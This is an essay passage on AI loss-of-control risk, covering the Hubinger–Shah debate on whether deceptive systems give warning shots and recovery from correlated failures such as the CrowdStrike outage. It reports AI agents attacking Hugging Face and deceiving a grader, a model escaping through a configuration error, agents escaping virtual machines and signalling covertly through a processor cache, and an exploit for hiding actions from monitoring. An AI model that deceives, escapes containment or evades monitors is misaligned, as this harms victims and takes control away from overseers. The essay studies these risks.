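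Evan Hubinger reached a similar conclusion from his argument that advanced systems will be very alike. He reasoned that a deceptive system gives itself away when it has to act before it is ready, because another system might act first or because people are about to replace it with one that has different goals. Deceptive systems with the same goals don't have these reasons to hurry, so they can all wait for the best moment, and an attempt they make together is much more likely to be irreversible.

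Rohin Shah replied with five ways in which a warning could still come, and Hubinger answered most of them.

| Shah's route to a warning | The reply |
|---|---|
| A system too crude to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that a more capable one built the same way would deceive people | Hubinger would not call this a warning about deception, because the system is not really deceiving anybody |
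| A misaligned system tries to deceive people, does it badly and gets caught | Less likely if all the systems act at once, because a joint attempt is harder to bungle |
| A capable misaligned system is about to be replaced and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail | Less likely, because its replacement will probably have similar goals |
| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | Just as likely as before, but Hubinger would not call it a warning shot, because the system has done no harm |
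| Another AI system demonstrates it | Shah himself agreed that this is less likely if the systems are alike |

Shah and Hubinger disagree partly because they use the word "warning" differently. Shah counted a deceptive model caught in training, and even the boat-racing system that circled for power-ups. Hubinger meant a deployed system that does visible harm. He accepted that a model too incompetent to hide its deception would probably be caught in training, but said developers would then simply not release it.

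Whether warnings come first depends partly on whether systems with the wrong goals would all have the same wrong goals, which Shah saw no reason to expect. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of seizing power today and its successor will have a 30% chance. If the successor shares its goals, the system does better to wait. If the successor has different goals, the system gains nothing by waiting and might as well try now. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a system that expects its goals to change has a reason to act early and clumsily. AI systems are also much better at some things than others, so one might misjudge its chances.

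The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and they cooperated, yet they still produced an obvious warning. But each agent's goal was to pass a test that would soon be over, so it had nothing to gain by waiting. Systems with short-term goals like these are the most likely to give themselves away, so the attack doesn't show that the systems in Hubinger's argument, which have long-term goals, would also produce a warning.

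### Reading the signs

If warnings do come, people still have to recognise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes watching for them the way intelligence agencies watch for an attack. It lists seven indicators, including scheming, deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and reports that researchers or users have already observed all seven. Its warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, to 5, where corrective measures no longer work. At level 1, indicators appear only in research. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in systems people are using, signs of deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

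The July attack doesn't fit this scale well. It took place during a test, which suggests level 1, but the agents harmed a real company, tried to deceive a grader and showed several indicators at once, which are features of level 4. The scale has a more serious weakness if Christiano is right that corrections can teach systems to wait. Visible incidents would then become rarer as the systems became more dangerous, and the warning level would fall.

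The institute also ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out their response to an incident, and concluded that policymakers knew little about what a loss of control could involve. Officials who have not thought about this in advance may treat an ambiguous incident as a minor security lapse, or overreact to a harmless one. Deciding beforehand what evidence would justify a pause would help with both problems. It would also guard against advocates who exaggerate weak evidence because they believe the danger is great, since the public may ignore a real alarm after a few false ones.

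Christiano was not optimistic about how people would react to warnings. In the talk he imagined a language model that threatens to kill a user's family unless it gets a good rating. He would have liked people to give up on language models after that, but he expected them to carry on.

### What OpenAI did after the July attack

The months after the Hugging Face attack are a partial test of that prediction, and OpenAI did not carry on as before. According to OpenAI, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research tasks in which they could execute code, and the new security work caused great cost and delay. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. The agents had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.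 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety document.

In September the company released its next flagship model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described a new test based on the attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

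Taken alone, a fall from 48% to zero looks like a problem solved. Within weeks, however, OpenAI had two further problems of a similar kind:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 September | A research model finds a way onto the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models |
| Late September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra |
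| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for deciding whether training can safely continue |
| 1 October | Training resumes without access to the live internet |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood Research report weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", which is close to what the new test was supposed to measure. The test may have been too narrow, or the newer model may have lost something that the older one had learned, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's figures. Either way, a perfect score on a test modelled on the last failure did not show that the next model would behave. In this case OpenAI noticed the problem before release,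 so the warning did some good.

The repairs to OpenAI's training systems have followed a similar pattern. After the July attack, OpenAI moved training into an "offline world" built from stored web pages, but in September a model got out through an error in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then set teams of its own agents to attack the new defences, according to a company post quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The agents escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate them, and found a way to signal to one another through the computer's hardware. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that they changed data in a processor's memory cache and timed how long it took to load.

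This could match the middle row of the table on repairs, where each fix holds until a more capable model finds the next gap. But unlike the September escape, the later discoveries came from OpenAI's own search, and it fixed those weaknesses before a model exploited them in training. If developers can keep finding weaknesses first, repairs could keep working for a long time. That depends on whether the agents doing the searching are honest about what they find, and those agents come from the same developer as the models they test.

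Outsiders have been able to check only some of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### What has lasted since October

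The restrictions on training have lasted longer than the pauses. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI still says it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also says that it monitors all internal use of the models with tools, and that its requirements slow releases. According to Engadget, OpenAI will keep training offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what those safeguards must be.

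The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the detailed arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases. So it restarted training under guidelines it had only just written, and judged for itself whether it had met them.

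The hold on new Astra models lasted nearly two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Bloomberg notes that the release fell days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore faced strong competitive pressure, yet it paused twice and gave up a release. This counts against the bleakest version of the slow accounts, in which competition prevents any company from stopping. Both companies have said that it would make sense to pace development.

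The July attack was an unusually easy warning to act on, though. The harm came within days, a named victim complained, and the evidence led back to one company, OpenAI, which bore much of the cost, far more than the tenth in the example of the company with the $10 million system. Failures in the Production Web or in gradual disempowerment would be spread over many firms and years, so no single company would have the same reason to stop.

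Even failures with a clear culprit can go unnoticed until somebody looks for them. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, compared with the five services in the original reports.

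## Whether society could recover

Hugging Face could recover from the July attack because its engineers still knew how to run the company. They cut off the agents' access, replaced the stolen credentials and carried on. Christiano's scenario needs a failure that people cannot undo, and that could happen for at least four reasons:

- People could restore the services eventually, but food, fuel or medicine runs out first.
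- People no longer have the skills or equipment to run the services without the systems that failed.
- The systems resist when people try to switch them off or correct them.
- People could remove the systems, but nobody with the power to do so wants to.

| Account | Why people cannot recover |
|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | It resists, and it is more capable than everybody who tries to stop it |
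| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Leaders see good results, and the systems together oppose large reforms |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | The surviving influence-seekers resist, and people need machines to do the repairs |
| Systems that keep the reports good | The systems control the sensors and stop anybody who intervenes |
| Production Web | Few people want to stop the supply of cheap goods until the firms can defend themselves |
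| Accumulating harms | A weakened society cannot restore one service before others fail |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions have no reason to bring people back, and people lose the means to insist |

A stockpile of food helps if repairs are merely slow, but it does nothing to change a government that is content with how its automated ministries work.

Systems can also become hard to correct without openly resisting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a mathematical model of developers who rely on AI to build and check the next generation of AI. This work can make later systems easier or harder to oversee. Each kind of work tends to lead to more of the same, and the helpful kind sometimes produces the harmful kind by accident. People who fall behind lose the AI help they would need to catch up, so the loss of control becomes stable.

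With the model's central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI work. Halving the rate of accidents brings it just below 10%, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. The model also assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, which EleutherAI says is not true today. In the typical run that ends badly, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do. If developers switched off all their AI at that point, they would have to rebuild their oversight while working at about an eleventh of their former speed.

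### Restarting 1,000 sites

Suppose, for illustration, that a shared fault shuts down 1,000 sites, such as waterworks and food depots. Repair crews can restart 100 sites a day, and the people who depend on each site have three days of supplies. After three days, the crews have restarted 300 sites, and the people who depend on the other 700 have run out. Restarting all of those takes another week, which is too long for anyone who needs clean water or insulin in the meantime.

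Let N be the number of failed sites, c the number that crews restart each day, r the days of reserves, and m the share of normal supply that staff can deliver by hand. The crews reach the last site in time if

N / c ≤ r / (1 − m)

Manual work makes reserves last longer because people draw on them only for the shortfall. If staff can deliver 70% of the normal supply by hand, a three-day reserve lasts ten days.

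| Change | Days to restart every site | Days the supplies last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 |
| Ten days of reserves | 10 | 10 |
| Crews restart 334 sites a day | 3 | 3 |
| Staff deliver 70% of supplies by hand | 10 | 10 |
| Only 300 sites share the fault | 3 | 3 |
| Five days of reserves, 150 restarts a day and 25% by hand | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Each change in the table is just enough for society to recover. The last row is probably the most realistic because it requires no single drastic improvement, whereas a country that relied on crews alone would need more than three times as many.

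Real crews would do better than this by restarting the most important sites first, but they might do worse if sites depend on one another. If the waterworks need electricity and the power station needs water, crews can't restart either without a workaround. Grid operators prepare for this by keeping some power stations that can start without outside electricity, and Spain had its grid running again by the morning after the 2025 blackout.

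### The CrowdStrike outage

The recovery from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a real restoration of this kind, on a much larger scale. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a configuration file with 21 fields to software that expected 20, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

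According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet loaded it. Some of the crashed computers recovered when their users restarted them. On others, a technician had to start the machine in Windows' restricted "safe mode", delete the file and restart it. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. By the evening of 24 July more than 97% of the Windows computers running its software were online, and by 29 July about 99% were, which is within the normal weekly variation. Those percentages include computers that never crashed, so the repaired share of the crashed ones was probably lower.

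*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repair at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina that had 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its devices. Most of the computers came back after a restart, 729 needed a technician, and the group recovered most devices within 24 hours. If every crash had needed a technician and the staff had fixed 729 a day, the repair would have taken about 12 days.

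ECU Health was also lucky with the timing. The update arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the patient records system, so many of its servers were not in use and escaped. Even where nearby computers were down, nurses could give medicines using mobile phones that the hospitals had handed out some months earlier. But more than two hours passed between the first reports and the call to the executive on duty.

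*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, detected by checking whether their systems still answered over the internet. About 58% of the hospital services timed in the study were back within six hours, and about 8% were out for more than two days.

Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover. Its staff reset 40,000 servers by hand, and its chief executive put the cost at $500 million over five days, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights and returned to normal four days after most other large carriers had nearly recovered. After restarting the computers, staff had to get the applications working together again, and the system that matches crews to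 flights was badly disrupted. Fortune (2024) had reported two days earlier that Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations.

Repair by hand worked after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage partly because the company's engineers found the cause quickly and the repair was much the same on every machine. The crashed computers did nothing to prevent the repair. More than 99% of the world's Windows computers still worked, so technicians could look up instructions, phone colleagues and travel to the machines.

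A correlated failure of AI judgement would in some ways be harder to fix than an outage caused by a faulty file. A technician can't delete bad judgement from a model. Operators could go back to an earlier version, but only if they had kept one that could still do the job and didn't have the same flaw. They might also take weeks to agree that anything was wrong, since the systems would keep running.

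An opponent makes recovery even slower. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of more than 24 days for hospitals that have to work without their systems after a cyberattack. The comparison with ECU Health's single day is loose, because attackers often lock or steal data as well. But these attackers are usually criminal gangs that want money and will go away, while an influence-seeking system would stay.

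### Whether people keep the skills

Staff can fall back on manual work only if they still know how to do it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians get worse at unaided work after using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published that study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology in August 2025.

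Researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors did without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

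The study was not randomised, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues were also cautious, writing that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site.

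A Norwegian trial then found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
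|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that almost none of this gain remained once the doctors stopped using AI, so they had apparently learned little from it.

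The two results don't clearly contradict each other. The Norwegian study had only six experienced doctors, so its figures are still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The conditions also differed, since the Norwegian doctors lost AI altogether, while the Polish doctors apparently switched between examinations with and without it.

Even if the Polish result is right, those doctors could still do the job, though less well. A society in which nobody had ever done the job without AI would be much worse off, and neither study covers that case. All of the Norwegian doctors, including the less experienced ones, had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

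Skilled staff can also lack something they need to do their work. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review, describes an attack on a hospital in Dax, France. The surgeons still knew how to operate, but the hospital tracked its sterilised instruments digitally and cancelled operations because it could no longer confirm that the instruments were safe. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed, and could not get through electronic doors in an emergency.

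### Whether a breakdown could be permanent by itself

Christiano thinks his scenario differs from an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards. Without them, people could keep trying to recover. If one method of restarting a power station failed, they could try another the next day, and no system would learn from their mistakes and block the next attempt.

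On the opposite view, people can lose control without anything else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a country that can no longer feed itself has lost a good deal of control, even if none of its machines still work. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could cause such a loss through disruption alone.

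But a severe breakdown would probably last only if it destroyed people's ability to make repairs. Suppose the crews in the example also depend on the failed sites. From the fourth day they lose a fifth of their capacity every day, as members run out of fuel, fall ill or stay at home to look after their families. They restart 80 sites on the fourth day, 64 on the fifth and 51 on the sixth. However long they continue, they restart fewer than 400 sites after the third day, so about 300 of the 1,000 never reopen.

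Mycenaean Greece is a partial example of a society recovering a lost skill. Its palaces collapsed around 1200 BC, and the script their clerks had used for keeping records disappeared with them. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept theirs. A worldwide failure of automation might leave no neighbours to learn from, and modern cities could not feed themselves for four weeks with the methods of 1900.

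The case for eventual recovery is stronger, though. The crew calculation leaves out help from restarted sites, and 700 working sites could probably support new crews. Some regions would be less automated than others. Survivors would have books, tools and scrap metal that no early civilisation had, and they could take as long as they needed. Their descendants would again decide their own future. Recovery would be much harder if the disaster also involved something that kept killing people, such as an engineered disease.

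Christiano seems right that surviving influence-seekers would make a permanent loss much more likely. They would need electricity and chip factories too, so they would compete with people for whatever still worked, and they could adapt to each attempt to remove them. But people might also keep a broken system in place. The quickest way to restore the food supply might be to restart the AI that had just failed, with the flaw still in it.

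### Reducing dependence

Christiano wrote that unaided people could hardly withstand a cascade of automation failures without an "explicit large-scale effort to reduce our dependence on potentially brittle machines". He added that such an effort might be very expensive, but gave no estimate.

The effort has to be large because an organisation's own precautions may not work when everybody needs them at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 sites has an emergency contract with the same repair company, which can restart 100 sites a day. Each site's plan looks sound because the company could restart that site within hours, but most of the plans would fail if all the sites went down together. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a company that can easily answer one formal request but can't answer 1,000 within the legal deadline.

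Preparing for recovery is expensive because most of the precautions are useless in ordinary years. A country would have to pay for unused stockpiles, crews with little to do, and older equipment that staff can operate by hand. Running several different AI models would add to the cost.

### Drills and shutdown plans

Some proposals would make each organisation show that it can work without AI for a set period, such as 72 hours. A chemical plant might list in advance the events that would require staff to turn the AI off, such as faulty sensor data or signs of hacking. The console operator would have authority to turn it off without asking anybody. The plant would set a target time, perhaps 30 minutes, for getting a unit stable under manual control, and test it in a drill. After the AI was turned back on, it would at first only give advice, while people ran the unit and compared its choices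 with their own.

Drills can reveal gaps that a review of written plans would miss, such as a newer operator at a chemical plant who has never run the unit without AI outside a training course. These plants already have separate safety equipment that can shut a unit down within seconds, but a safe shutdown doesn't help customers who need the product. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals also often prepare poorly for working without their computers, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors.

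Some industries already have rules of this kind, though the rules mostly concern computers and automation in general:

- American airlines must train their pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including recovery from a stall.
- The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required banks and insurers to test their continuity plans for computer failures at least once a year.
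- The US security rule for health records, which dates from 2003, requires hospitals to have a plan for working through an emergency. In its original form it let them decide whether testing the plan was reasonable.
- The EU's AI Act will require that people overseeing a high-risk AI system can stop it safely, once those parts of the law apply. It does not generally require the organisation to be able to do the work without the system.

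California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down completely and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. These requirements become harder to reconcile as dependence on AI grows. If a model runs hospitals, ports and power stations, switching it off could cause the same disaster as its failure, and officials might hesitate until it was too late. The value of a shutdown plan therefore depends on how well people can run these services manually.

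Nearly all of these rules apply to one organisation at a time. A hospital that turns off its AI for a drill can still send patients to another hospital and call its suppliers. A drill for correlated failure would have to involve many organisations on the same day, and none of the rules above requires such a drill for AI.

### Who would pay for spare people

Competition makes it hard for companies to keep human reserves. Suppose a haulage company would make a profit of 5% of its revenue, but spends 3% on drivers and dispatchers who could take over from its AI, leaving 2%. A rival without this reserve can charge 3% less and still make the same profit, so the first company loses its customers. Most of the benefit of the reserve would go to people who did not pay for it.

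Governments can remove this disadvantage by making every company keep a reserve. They already maintain reserves for other emergencies. Most oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency have to hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and every country with an army pays soldiers to train for wars that may never happen.

A country might still worry about foreign rivals. Christiano expected states that slowed down AI to fall behind economically and militarily. But a reserve doesn't require a country to stop using AI. If an economy were growing by 20% a year, giving up 3% of its output would set it back by about two months, provided the expense didn't also slow its growth. The argument is weaker for armed forces. If automated weapons react far faster than people, a reserve of human crews might be no use in a war, and war is one of the shocks Christiano thought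 could set off a catastrophe.

Skills are also harder to store than oil, because people have to keep practising them. They could practise by doing part of their ordinary work without AI, which would also test the fallback. If the Polish counts cover the same period, though, the doctors were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, practising part of the time would not be enough, and the reserve would need people who work entirely without AI for long periods.
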